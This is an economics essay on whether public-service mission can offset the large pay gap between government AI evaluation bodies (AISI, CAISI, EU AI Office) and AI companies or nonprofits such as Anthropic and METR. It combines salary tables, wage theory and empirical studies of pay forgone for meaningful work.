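# Can Mission Substitute for Salary in Staffing Government AI Evaluation Bodies?

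## The work, the pay and the size of the gap

An AI evaluation body is a government unit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or enforces rules on them. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union has its AI Office. These bodies recruit from the same small pool of engineers and researchers as the companies whose models they examine, and the companies pay far more. Governments offer mission instead, meaning the purpose workers see in an organisation, which they may value as they value pay. The pay gap that mission would have to make up for varies enormously from one kind of worker to another.

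### What the three bodies do

AISI grew out of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and launched at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is a research institution within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, its staff have access to several frontier models, the most capable of their generation, before the developers release them. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, pointed out that in autumn 2025 AISI had no equivalent of the EU's AI law to enforce. Its influence therefore depended on ministers and companies heeding its findings.

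CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, was later renamed CAISI, and became CAISSI in 2026. This section uses "CAISI" for the body under all its names. Its Frontier Assessment team evaluates American and foreign AI systems and tracks international competition in AI. The team also works with other teams to assess risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, according to a CAISI notice for a technical post.

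The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcing the AI Act. Its staff evaluate general-purpose models and investigate possible infringements. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), they can demand documents from a company, order corrective action and impose fines. Transformer reports that fines can reach 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

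The work requires people who could build frontier models because testing for a dangerous ability is machine-learning engineering. To get the model to perform at its best, the evaluator has to connect it to tools, write the software that lets it act over many steps, and sometimes train it further. If the model then fails to break into a test network, either it lacks the ability or the evaluator did not know how to bring it out, and someone who has trained such models is much better placed to tell which. A regulator reading a company's safety documents has a similar problem because she needs to know what a competent developer would have measured and left out. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that rules will target the right things only if the people designing them know in detail how developers train and deploy models.

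The bodies recruit technical specialists who could also apply to AI companies. For the senior grade of a post evaluating biological AI models, CAISI lists having written "a widely-used benchmark or model" as an example of the skill it wants. The European Commission seeks specialists in large-scale pre-training, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and the protection of model weights from theft. The bodies also employ lawyers, policy staff and operations staff, who have more ordinary job options, and only about 90 of AISI's roughly 250 staff were technical in August 2025. The pay problem therefore concerns a minority of posts, but the bodies can't test models without them.

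### What governments pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has five levels of technical salary, numbered 3 to 7, running from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines the base pay for the civil service grade with a technical allowance that tops it up to the advertised total. AISI says the allowance is ordinary salary, not a budget for equipment or training. At Level 7 the allowance is nearly as large as the base. These posts are outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists.

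The table compares the AI Security Institute's 2025 advertisement for a *Research Scientist* with its August 2026 *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling AI agents. The last column applies the 2026 employer pension rate of 28.97% to the rise in base salary.

| Level | Total salary, both years | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2025 | Allowance, 2026 | Added employer pension contribution |
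|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £29,280–39,280 | £25,150–35,150 | £1,196 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £42,505–52,505 | £37,645–47,645 | £1,408 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £49,195–59,195 | £43,380–53,380 | £1,685 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £56,230–66,230 | £50,395–60,395 | £1,690 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £76,230 | £70,395 | £1,690 |

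Base pay rose by between 8.5% and 11.6%, and at every level the allowance fell by the same amount in pounds. AISI seems to fix the total and use the allowance to make up the difference, so a rise in civil service base pay doesn't raise the salary it offers new recruits. They gain only a larger employer pension contribution, which is calculated on the base and not on the allowance. Staff already in post may have had increases that an advertisement would not show.

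That gain raised the whole package by only 1.6% at the bottom of Level 3 and 1.0% at Level 7, counting the pension contribution at the same rate in both years. Inflation at the Bank of England's 2% target would have left every level worse off, and UK inflation stayed above the target throughout 2025. If prices rose by 3% between the two advertisements, £145,000 in 2026 bought what about £140,800 had bought a year earlier. A Level 7 researcher would have lost about £4,200 in spending power and gained £1,690 in pension contributions, which can't be used for current expenses. At the bottom of Level 3, the loss would be about £1,900 and the pension gain £1,200.

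AISI's first advertisements, in November 2023, offered between £85,000 and £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. One of those posts already combined a base salary of £54,710 with an allowance of at least £50,290. The top figure has risen by £10,000, or 7.4%, in nearly three years, though this is only a rough comparison because the posts are not identical.

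CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) advertised a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 a year in February 2026. The range covers two pay bands, one for people who can carry out technical AI research or build software systems and a higher one for people who can design the research and lead a team. NIST hired under a special authority for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates". The authority speeds up hiring by letting NIST skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants, but it does not raise the salary. CAISI may extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It may also require a trial year, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest.

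Transformer found salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 in EU AI Office job postings in 2025. The office hires many of its specialists as contract agents, who are temporary staff on fixed pay grades. In its call for about 40 such posts in 2027, the European Commission places technology specialists in function group IV, the same group as legal officers and operations specialists. The initial contract is for one year and can be extended to six. Candidates must be EU citizens, and those hired must work in Brussels.

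EU salaries are worth more than they look because staff pay tax on them to the Union, at low rates, and not to the country they live in. Even on the generous assumption that an EU salary is untaxed and an outside salary loses half its value to tax, $120,000 from the Commission would be worth $240,000 from a company. Speaking of the salaries before any tax adjustment, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that they would be good in almost any other line of work but don't compete with what AI expertise commands.

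### What companies and nonprofits pay

The clearest recent evidence on company pay comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had to disclose its staff costs before listing its shares. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the company's average compensation cost in the third quarter of 2026 was $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year.

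Most of Anthropic's staff costs that quarter were equity. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), citing Business Insider's account of the filing, reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on 5,300 staff, of which $1.1 billion was for shares. Annualized, that is roughly $830,000 per employee in equity and $450,000 in salary, bonus, benefits and employer payroll tax.

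These averages cover all staff, including salespeople and lawyers, so the figure for a senior researcher is probably higher. The $450,000 includes benefits and payroll tax, so it overstates salary. The equity figure is an accounting charge, and under US rules a company values share awards at the date it grants them, so an employee who received shares before the price rose has gained much more than the charge. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026), an article from November 2026, put the average employee's expected worth after the listing at over $40 million, and that of at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more.

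An employee who leaves keeps the value of any shares they already own outright, unless ethics rules force a sale, and gives up only future pay and shares not yet earned, so $40 million is not the price of hiring them away. A stock market listing could help governments a little by creating a group of experienced people who no longer need a large salary. But a newcomer who chooses government for a first job gives up all the shares they would have earned at a company.

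Anthropic also has room to pay more. Its staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 but only 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家. The company made a net loss of $104 billion in those nine months, but its staff costs were small by comparison, at $4.8 billion.

The highest pay comes from individual deals. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after one year. Such offers are rare, and their headline value usually depends on the share price and on the recruit staying for years. Still, Transformer reports that technical workers at the top companies "can easily earn" seven-figure packages, with a few reaching hundreds of millions.

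Nonprofit evaluators are a useful comparison because they do much the same work as AISI and CAISI but have no shares to offer staff. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews companies' risk assessments. In 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advertised a base salary of $286,000 to $503,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* raises the possibility of "much higher" pay for exceptional researchers. METR's *Careers* describes the organisation's base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs and lists a retirement contribution that matches the employee's own up to 8% of salary.

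METR's pay has also risen quickly. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By December 2025 the range for a research post was $250,000 to $450,000, and the 2026 range is another 12% to 14% higher. AISI's totals did not change between its 2025 and 2026 advertisements. METR's appeal is its purpose, but it still chose to raise pay with the market. That does not prove it had to, since it may just have had generous donors, but its managers evidently did not want to rely on purpose alone.

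### The pay gap for three kinds of worker

In labour economics, a worker's outside option is the best job she could have elsewhere, counting pay, equity and mission. For a CAISI evaluator, it might be a research post at Anthropic. The pay gap is how much less she earns in government than she would in her outside option, as a share of the outside pay. Someone who earns $200,000 in government and could earn $500,000 at a company faces a gap of 60%.

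If she takes the government job, the $300,000 she forgoes is a compensating differential, the pay a worker gives up for a job's attractions or receives for its drawbacks. Night-shift workers, for example, often earn extra for their hours, and a candidate might want extra pay to accept CAISI's trial year.

Public service motivation is a person's readiness to work for the public good for its own sake. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. An engineer who would choose a government laboratory over a private one at equal pay, because the public benefits, has some of this motivation. People also accept lower pay for other reasons. Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter, told The Stack that the security clearance that comes with government work makes a candidate more valuable to later employers. If she is right, some of the pay people give up is an investment in their later careers.

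The table below compares advertised public pay with outside pay for a junior engineer, a senior researcher and a star. It converts pounds at $1.35 and leaves out pensions and tax. The senior researcher appears twice, once compared with salary alone and once with a package that includes equity, because equity makes such a large difference.

| Worker | Outside pay per year | AISI pay and gap | CAISI pay and gap | EU AI Office pay and gap |
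|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer, salary only | $286,000 (bottom of the METR range) | $88,000; 69% | $122,000; 57% | $55,000; 81% |
| Senior researcher, salary only | $503,000 (top of the METR range) | $196,000; 61% | $197,000; 61% | $120,000; 76% |
| Senior researcher, with equity | $1.28 million (Anthropic's average cost per employee, from Kabir) | $196,000; 85% | $197,000; 85% | $120,000; 91% |
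| Star | $250 million (the Meta package in Kabir, spread over four years) | $196,000; over 99.9% | $197,000; over 99.9% | $120,000; over 99.9% |

The junior row is the least certain. Anthropic's disclosed average does not separate junior staff, so the table uses the bottom of METR's range instead, and METR hires so selectively that many junior engineers could not get a job there. For someone who would otherwise work at an ordinary software firm, the gap would be smaller and might vanish. A junior engineer with an offer from a frontier company would also get shares, so her gap is wider than the table shows. The low end of the EU range may also be for non-technical posts.

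The pay gap for a senior researcher depends more on which outside employer is used for comparison than on which government is hiring. AISI and CAISI both pay about two-fifths of METR's top salary and less than a sixth of Anthropic's average package. Anthropic's figure includes benefits, so it is fair to add AISI's pension contribution, but that only narrows AISI's gap with Anthropic from 85% to 82%. The generous tax adjustment narrows the EU's gap from 91% to 81%. METR and Anthropic are both based in California, and a researcher determined to stay in London or Brussels may have a less lucrative alternative. But Siddhi Pal, who studies AI policy at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that many sought-after European experts do move to the United States for the money.

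The star's gap hardly depends on the assumptions behind it, since spreading the Meta package over ten years instead of four would still leave a gap of 99.8%. No pay reform that a finance ministry would approve could visibly narrow it, so a government that wants such a person must find one who no longer cares about the money or already has enough. The senior researcher's salary gap would be easier to close. Matching METR's top rate would cost CAISI about $306,000 more per person per year, which is a lot for a public employer but conceivable for a few dozen posts.

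The gap between AISI's pay and market pay is widest for the most skilled staff because of pay compression, a narrow range between the lowest and highest pay in an organisation. AISI's highest technical salary is 2.2 times its lowest, while the Meta package is hundreds of times METR's lowest salary. If AISI raised pay uniformly across its levels, much of the money would therefore go where the gap is smallest.

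These percentages leave out part of the outside option, because companies offer mission too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. A candidate who believes this can have both a purpose and shares. METR offers her a purpose and about two and a half times CAISI's top salary. Mission helps a government recruit her only to the extent that she values public work more than the work these other employers offer.

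## What theory says about mission and wages

An engineer choosing between a government post and a company job weighs the pay and purpose of each. Economists analyse such choices with the theory of equalising differences, which goes back to Adam Smith and owes its modern form to Sherwin Rosen. In *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Williams (2015) explains Rosen's central idea that a worker sells her labour and at the same time buys the attributes of her job. A worker who takes a lower-paid job to avoid a dusty factory is buying clean air, and an engineer who takes a pay cut to join AISI is likewise buying the chance to contribute to its mission.

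### The joining condition

For a worker choosing between government and one private employer, the theory comes down to a single inequality. She joins the government if

w_g + m_g ≥ w_p + m_p

A candidate's annual pay, including equity, is w_g in government and w_p in the private job, which could be at a company or a nonprofit. The value she puts on the government's mission, m_g, is the most pay she would give up each year to work on it instead of doing the same tasks for no purpose she cares about. The value she puts on the private employer's mission is m_p.

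Rearranging gives m_g − m_p ≥ w_p − w_g. The left side is her mission advantage, or how much more she values the government's mission than the private employer's, and the right side is the pay gap in dollars. Suppose a company offers her $500,000 and the government offers $200,000. If she values the government's mission at $350,000 and the company's at nothing, she joins the government. If she also values the company's mission at $100,000, her mission advantage falls to $250,000 and she takes the company job, even though she values the government's mission as much as before.

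A company with a safety mission is a more serious competitor for staff than its salaries suggest, because it offers a mission as well as pay. Delfgaauw and Dur (2002), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, accept that their case for paying motivated workers less becomes weaker if other employers offer jobs with the same intrinsic qualities. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, recognize that profit-making firms can have missions too, and give the cosmetics company Body Shop as an example. Anthropic's stated purpose is much closer to what AISI and CAISI offer than anything a bank or an advertising firm could offer.

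People will disagree about how CAISI's mission compares with Anthropic's. An engineer who thinks that safety depends on what happens inside the companies may value Anthropic's mission more, and then the government would have to pay her more than Anthropic does. Another may think that building frontier models is harmful. The value she places on the company's mission, m_p, is then negative, and the government could recruit her even if its own mission didn't inspire her.

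Because m is an amount of money, it also depends on how much money a person has. An Anthropic employee whose shares have made her rich can give up $500,000 a year more easily than a colleague with a mortgage who believes in public work just as strongly. A high m therefore doesn't prove that someone is unusually public-spirited.

### The marginal recruit

Workers differ widely in what they want from an employer. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would prefer to work for. A government with few posts can use this by hiring the people who value its mission most. The salary it needs to offer depends on the marginal recruit, the last person it must attract to fill its posts. Anyone who values the mission more than that person would have accepted less. Rosen uses the term "rent" for the difference between their pay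 and the lowest pay they would accept.

In an invented example, 5,000 people are qualified to evaluate AI models, and each could earn $500,000 elsewhere. Their mission advantage follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $150,000. The typical person thus has no preference between the government's mission and a company's, and about two-thirds of people are within $150,000 of zero. The evaluation body pays everyone the same salary and can hire anyone who prefers its offer.

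| People the body must attract | Share of the pool | Mission advantage of the marginal recruit | Salary the body must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | $308,000 | $192,000 |
| 150 | 3% | $282,000 | $218,000 |
| 200 | 4% | $263,000 | $237,000 |
| 300 | 6% | $233,000 | $267,000 |
| 2,500 | 50% | $0 | $500,000 |

With 100 posts, the body can recruit from the 2% of qualified people who care most about its mission and pay them $192,000, slightly less than CAISI's top salary. The average qualified person would want $500,000, but the body doesn't need to hire that person. So mission can make up most of the salary gap in a small organisation even if the typical engineer doesn't care about public work.

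A survey of current staff would also be a poor guide to the pay the body needs to offer. Their mission advantage averages about $363,000, so the survey might suggest that they would work for $137,000. But at that pay, only about 39 of the 100 would still prefer to stay.

Tripling the staff to 300 posts means hiring people who care less about the mission, so the salary rises to $267,000. If the original staff get the same rise, the payroll more than quadruples, from $19 million to $80 million.

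Replacing staff has a similar effect. Suppose half of the 100 leave and don't return. The body must attract 50 people who preferred their outside jobs when it was paying $192,000, so it has to offer $218,000. If it loses half its staff four times, it will have hired 300 people to keep 100 posts filled, and it will need to offer the same salary as a body three times its size. New entrants to the field would help only a little. If 500 qualified people with the same spread of values entered each year, only about ten of them would accept the original $192,000.

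The example optimistically assumes that all 5,000 people consider the government's offer. If only half do, filling the first 100 posts takes a salary of $237,000. Outside pay matters even more. If it rose to $700,000, only about two people in the pool would still work for $192,000. That figure depends on the normal distribution, which puts very few people at the extremes, and a real labour market might contain more people willing to give up that much pay. Studies of how much pay people give up for work they value can help replace the example's invented spread with a measured one.

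A government body that relies on enthusiasts is badly exposed to companies that appeal to the same people. Competing missions can raise the salary it has to pay in two ways. If every candidate came to value the companies' missions by $100,000 more, the body would have to raise its salary for 100 posts by the same amount, to $292,000. Alternatively, the companies' work might become so similar to the government's that everyone's preference between them, in either direction, was only half as strong. The average preference would still be zero, but the top 2% of candidates would now have a mission advantage of only $154,000 or more, and the salary would have to rise to $346,000.

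### Public service motivation

Rosen's theory takes people's preferences as given. In 1990 James Perry and Lois Wise, two scholars of public administration, tried to describe the preference that draws people to government. They defined public service motivation as a "predisposition to respond to motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions", and conjectured that people with more of it would be more likely to seek public jobs. Perry later wrote a 24-item questionnaire to measure it, with questions on attraction to policymaking, civic duty, commitment to the public interest and self-sacrifice.

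According to Perry's *The Growth of Public Service Motivation Research* (2011), two decades of research largely supported the conjecture. One study of 747 moves from private to public employment found that highly motivated people were much more likely to make them. Other studies found that such people were also more inclined to stay. It is less clear whether they do better work, because several early positive results relied on employees' ratings of their own performance. Perry also acknowledges that the field has depended mostly on surveys taken at a single point in time. Such surveys make it hard to tell whether motivated people choose government or government employees come to describe themselves as motivated.

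A questionnaire score also doesn't measure how much pay a person would give up. Someone at the top of Perry's scale may be willing to give up $20,000 for public work but not $300,000. The research gives good reason to think that m_g varies between people and affects who joins, but it doesn't show that m_g is large enough to cover the pay gaps in AI.

The definition of public service motivation also matters, because AI companies can't compete for the motive if only public institutions can satisfy it, as the 1990 wording suggests. Researchers have since broadened the definition to include a general wish to do good for others and for society, which a job at METR or on a company's safety team might satisfy equally well. Perry cites a study in which people with high public service motivation looked for ways to serve in whatever sector they worked, for instance through unpaid legal or professional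 work at private firms. This favours the broader definition, under which government has less of an advantage in recruiting such people.

### Matching people to missions

Besley and Ghatak study what happens after a motivated worker is matched with an employer who shares her goals. In their model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort, e, is the probability that it succeeds. Effort costs her e²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. The employer can't observe effort but can pay a bonus, b, for success. The worker also values success itself by an amount θ, which is larger when the employer's mission matches her own.

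The worker chooses the effort that gives her the most benefit after its cost, e = b + θ, where b is the bonus for success and θ is the value she places on success itself. A dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of motivation therefore have the same effect on how hard she works. The employer values success at π and wants effort without paying too much in bonuses. If the worker has no good outside offer, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between the two valuations, (π − θ)/2, or zero if she values success more than the employer does.

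Suppose π is 0.6. A worker who doesn't care about the mission has θ = 0, gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A well-matched worker with θ = 0.2 gets a smaller bonus of 0.2 but puts in more effort and succeeds 40% of the time.

In AI evaluation, a manager can't easily tell whether an evaluator who found no dangerous ability gave up too early. A bonus for each completed evaluation could make this problem worse by rewarding evaluators for stopping. An evaluator who wants to know the answer will keep trying without a bonus.

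In Besley and Ghatak's model, a job with weak incentives can still require a high salary if the worker has a good outside offer. To keep her, the employer must match the outside market less a discount equal to her motivation. That discount doesn't grow when outside pay does, so a mission worth $300,000 to someone would make up for 60% of a $500,000 salary but only 23% of Anthropic's average package of about $1.28 million.

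Evidence from hospitals gives some support for this. Besley and Ghatak cite studies showing that nonprofit hospitals used performance bonuses for managers less than for-profit hospitals did. As managed care increased competition in American health care, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. Besley and Ghatak attribute the change to managers' better outside opportunities, although other effects of competition could also explain it.

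Matching has a weakness particular to government, where elections can change the mission. An engineer who joined the US AI Safety Institute to reduce the risk of catastrophe may value her job less under an administration that cares more about competing with China. In the model, her effort falls even though her pay is unchanged, and the damage lasts until the body has hired people who believe in the new mission. Staff who believe strongly in the old mission may also resist changes for the better.

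### Does low pay select for dedication?

Some economists argue that low pay can be useful in itself because it keeps out people who don't care about the work. Heyes (2003) argues in *The Economics of Vocation* that if nursing is a vocation, higher wages lower the average quality of applicants.

Delfgaauw and Dur work out the argument for an employer with one vacancy. Workers differ in how much they would enjoy the job, and the employer can't see who would enjoy it most. Raising the wage makes the employer more likely to fill the post, but the extra applicants are people who wouldn't have applied at the old wage, so they are less motivated on average. The best wage balances the risk of an empty post against the cost of overpaying and the risk of hiring someone indifferent. It has to be above the lowest wage the most motivated candidate would accept, because applying takes time and nobody will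 apply unless they expect the job to make up for it.

In the example of 5,000 engineers, suppose the body kept its 100 posts but paid $267,000 instead of $192,000. Three hundred people would want the jobs. If the body chose among them at random, the average mission advantage of its staff would fall from $363,000 to $298,000. If it could identify the 100 most motivated, it would hire the same people as before, but at a higher salary. Low pay is therefore useful as a filter only when the employer is a poor judge of motivation. Delfgaauw and Dur find that the filter becomes unnecessary when applicants can credibly show how motivated they are, as an engineer does by having already taken a pay cut to do safety research.

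*'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision* (Francois, 2000) offers less direct support for substituting mission for salary. It identifies conditions under which a government bureaucracy is better than a private firm at getting effort from people who care about a service. This can happen because government has no owner to pocket the benefit of their extra work. That is an argument for having the government do the work, but it doesn't follow that the government should pay badly.

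Low pay may also select for the wrong trait. *Incentives and Workers' Motivation in the Public Sector* (2004) models public jobs in which nobody can verify effort, and finds that they are highly attractive to lazy workers, who may crowd out the dedicated ones. A person who accepts $192,000 instead of $500,000 has shown only that something about the job is worth the $308,000 difference to her, which could be the mission or the prospect of an undemanding job. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, objects that the nursing argument conflicts with the evidence.

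The most serious problem for AI evaluation bodies is that low pay may deter able candidates. Delfgaauw and Dur assume that all workers could do equally well elsewhere, which is reasonable for some occupations but false for AI researchers. *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation* (Barigozzi, Burani and Raggi, 2014) instead lets outside pay rise with ability. A given salary then appeals both to people who care a lot about the work and to people who can't earn much elsewhere.

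For example, a competent engineer who could earn $300,000 elsewhere, but would give up $120,000 of it for the mission, would work for the government for $180,000. An outstanding engineer who could earn $600,000, and would give up $350,000, would need $250,000. At CAISI's top salary of about $197,000, the government could hire only the competent engineer, even though the outstanding one would give up nearly three times as much pay for the mission. Raising pay to $250,000 would improve both the ability and the dedication of the applicants.

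The result reverses if the outstanding engineer has a mission advantage of $450,000. She would then accept $150,000, and raising the salary to $180,000 would add only the less able and less dedicated candidate. Barigozzi and colleagues show that when abler people are also more motivated, either outcome is possible, depending on whether mission advantage or outside pay rises faster with ability. If the two traits are unrelated, or if abler people are less motivated, higher pay attracts abler but less motivated candidates.

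The pay figures suggest that low pay is more likely to deter able people from joining government AI evaluation bodies than to select for dedicated ones, at least in senior technical posts. CAISI's salaries fall short of METR's by about $164,000 at the bottom of the range and $306,000 at the top. A senior researcher would therefore have to value the public mission at $142,000 more than a junior one to be equally willing to join. Measured against Anthropic's average package, the difference is about $920,000. Some senior people may be rich enough to value the mission that much more, but most probably do not. Selection for dedication is more plausible among policy staff, whose outside options vary less.

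However, Barigozzi and colleagues also show that, at any given salary, a sector with a mission attracts more able people on average than it would without one, because some people with good outside offers come for the work.

### What the evidence would have to show

These theories disagree about what happens when pay or mission changes, so evidence can count against them.

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
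|---|---|---|
| Joining condition | Recruitment falls as the pay gap widens or as rival employers offer a similar mission | The number and quality of recruits barely respond to either |
| Public service motivation | At the same pay gap, people with high scores are more likely to join and stay | Scores measured before people choose a job don't predict their choice |
| Mission matching | A change of mission reduces effort and drives out existing staff even if pay is unchanged | Staff stay and work as before under a mission they dislike |
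| Low pay selects for dedication | Higher pay attracts more applicants, who are less motivated on average | Applicants are equally or more motivated at higher pay |
| Low pay keeps out ability | Higher pay attracts abler applicants, whose motivation may be higher or lower | Applicants are no abler at higher pay |

The last two predictions can both be true, as they would be if ability and motivation were unrelated. Experiments that vary the advertised salary and measure both traits can show how much of one a government gives up to get the other. Resignations can also test whether mission makes up for the pay gap equally well at every level of ability. If it does, the best evaluators should be no more likely than their colleagues to leave when company pay rises; otherwise, they should leave first. The organisation's overall attrition rate might not reveal this, since the few people with million-dollar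 offers could all resign while most of the staff stayed.

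## How much pay people give up for work they value

Most estimates of what people give up for work they value fall between 5% and 30% of pay. The most direct test would be to offer one person two jobs that differ only in purpose and pay, then raise the pay of one until she changed her mind. Nobody can do that with real careers, so researchers have used job offers, payroll records, bids for small jobs and questionnaires.

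### Several offers to one scientist

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), Stern surveyed PhD biologists who were choosing between job offers. Most were finishing temporary research posts. Sixty-six of them had at least two offers of research jobs, 166 in all. Stern compared the salary in each offer with the scientific freedom it allowed, especially permission to publish results in journals.

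Across all job offers, regardless of who received them, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3% more than jobs that didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Among offers made to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less.

The discount disappears in the first comparison because better scientists get higher offers for both kinds of job. Suppose a strong biologist can earn $88,000 in a job that forbids publishing or $66,000 in one that allows it, while a weaker biologist can earn $64,000 or $48,000. Either would give up 25% of her pay to publish. If only the stronger one chooses to publish, they earn $66,000 and $64,000, and the job that allows publishing appears to pay 3% more.

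Researchers who compare pay across different people usually adjust for education and experience. According to Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers*, that approach assumes workers who look alike on paper have roughly equal access to all jobs. This assumption plainly fails for AI researchers. An evaluator who left a frontier company for CAISI may still earn more than the average programmer with the same degree, so the comparison would show no loss of pay.

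Stern's estimate is less reliable than its fame suggests. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the result probably depends on about a dozen that did not. When he left out university jobs, the discount was somewhat smaller and only marginally significant. He accounted for whether an offer included stock options but not for their value, which would be a serious omission in a study of AI companies. He also measured what employers offered rather than which jobs the biologists chose, and any biologist who took the better-paid job gave up no pay.

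Freedom to publish also differs from a mission, because a scientist may want to publish to advance knowledge or to get her next job. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists on how much extra pay they would need to accept an industry job that restricted publishing. Some would have accepted the restriction without extra pay. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less compensation than those who saw them as a way to advance knowledge. Abler and better-trained scientists wanted more.

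If AI researchers are similar, freedom to publish would appeal most to the people evaluation bodies find hardest to hire, and it adds nothing to the salary bill. But evaluation bodies would lose this advantage over any company that let its own safety researchers publish.

### Pay in Swedish companies

Payroll records cover many workers but don't show the offers they turned down. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) studied the Swedish private sector from 2001 to 2017. They had 300 people rate 95 industries on environmental sustainability, then compared pay in the top fifth of industries with pay elsewhere for similar workers in the same occupation. Their main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests had recorded men's cognitive ability and traits such as persistence. Workers in the sustainable industries earned 8.4% less. For IT specialists,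 the closest group to AI engineers, the difference was 9.8%.

Krueger and colleagues also followed individuals who moved between sustainable and other industries, and found a smaller discount of 5.1%. Differences in ability may not explain why the earlier figure was larger, because the discount among movers was still 5.0% when the researchers compared them with one another rather than tracking each person's pay across moves. Among people who never moved, it was 9.7%. People who care most about sustainability may choose one type of industry and stay in it, although other lasting differences between the groups could also explain the result.

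Other attractions of the job don't seem to account for the discount. Full-time staff in sustainable industries were less likely than others to work under 40 hours a week and faced a higher risk of losing their jobs. Their pay also didn't catch up with age or tenure. The discount was between 7% and 10% at every age the researchers examined from 30 to 55, and staff with more than ten years at the same employer still earned about 4% less.

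It is less clear whether the result applies to other missions. Industries that the raters considered socially responsible paid no less than others, which weakens the case that workers will accept a pay cut for any good cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest this may be because high wages themselves make an industry look responsible.

A change in a firm's reputation may also affect what it pays. Pay was 1.5% to 1.9% higher in years when a firm attracted new bad publicity over its environmental, social or governance record. If staff were demanding more money to work for a tarnished employer, an evaluation body whose mission lost its appeal would face the same demand. But the extra pay could also have been for a heavier workload during the crisis.

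In *A green wage premium?*, Godøy and Isaksen find that green firms pay more than average after adjusting for how workers sort themselves across firms, which seems to contradict the Swedish result. But high-carbon firms pay a premium about twice as large, so moving from one to a green firm would still tend to cut a worker's pay. Godøy and Isaksen think the green premium comes from innovative, high-revenue firms that share their gains with staff. Anthropic, with its public purpose and high pay, resembles those firms.

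Teachers and social workers are more like government evaluators, because the purpose of the job is a large part of its appeal. Krueger and colleagues estimate that Swedish teachers earn about 30% less than comparable workers and social workers about 20% less. Those figures also include the effects of holidays, job security and the way public employers set pay, so they probably overstate how much pay people give up for the mission alone.

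Economists have long suggested that nonprofit staff donate part of their labour by accepting lower wages. But *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports that comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit wages, including one by Laura Leete in 2001, have produced mixed results. One difficulty, for which Burbano cites Anne Preston's 1989 work, is that less productive workers may choose nonprofits, which would lower wages there even if no one had given up pay. Nonprofit status is also a poor guide to salary. METR's staff, for example, mainly give up equity rather than salary.

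### Bids from people who didn't know they were in an experiment

Burbano randomly varied what workers learned about an employer, which avoided the problem that different people choose different employers. She first posed as a firm on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Some of the 434 workers read about the firm's charitable giving. All of them then stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. They had reason to answer honestly, because Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the job only to those who had said they would accept that amount.

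Workers who read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8. The difference, about 12% in Burbano's main estimate, was only marginally significant. The message had a much stronger effect on workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without it, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers did, and with it they gave up most of that extra pay. This suggests that more capable people also care more about mission, though interpreting an image for a few cents is very different from evaluating a frontier model.

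The message may have worked by making the employer seem trustworthy. Workers who took the charitable giving as a sign that the firm would treat them well asked for lower pay. An unknown firm on the internet might refuse to pay, so workers will accept less from one they trust. Trust should matter less to an applicant at NIST, who can be fairly confident that the US government will pay her.

Burbano's other experiment used Elance, a website where freelancers bid for longer jobs. A real start-up advertised data-entry work, and some of the 79 bidders read a short statement that the company aimed to benefit the community and the environment. Those who read the statement bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among those who didn't.

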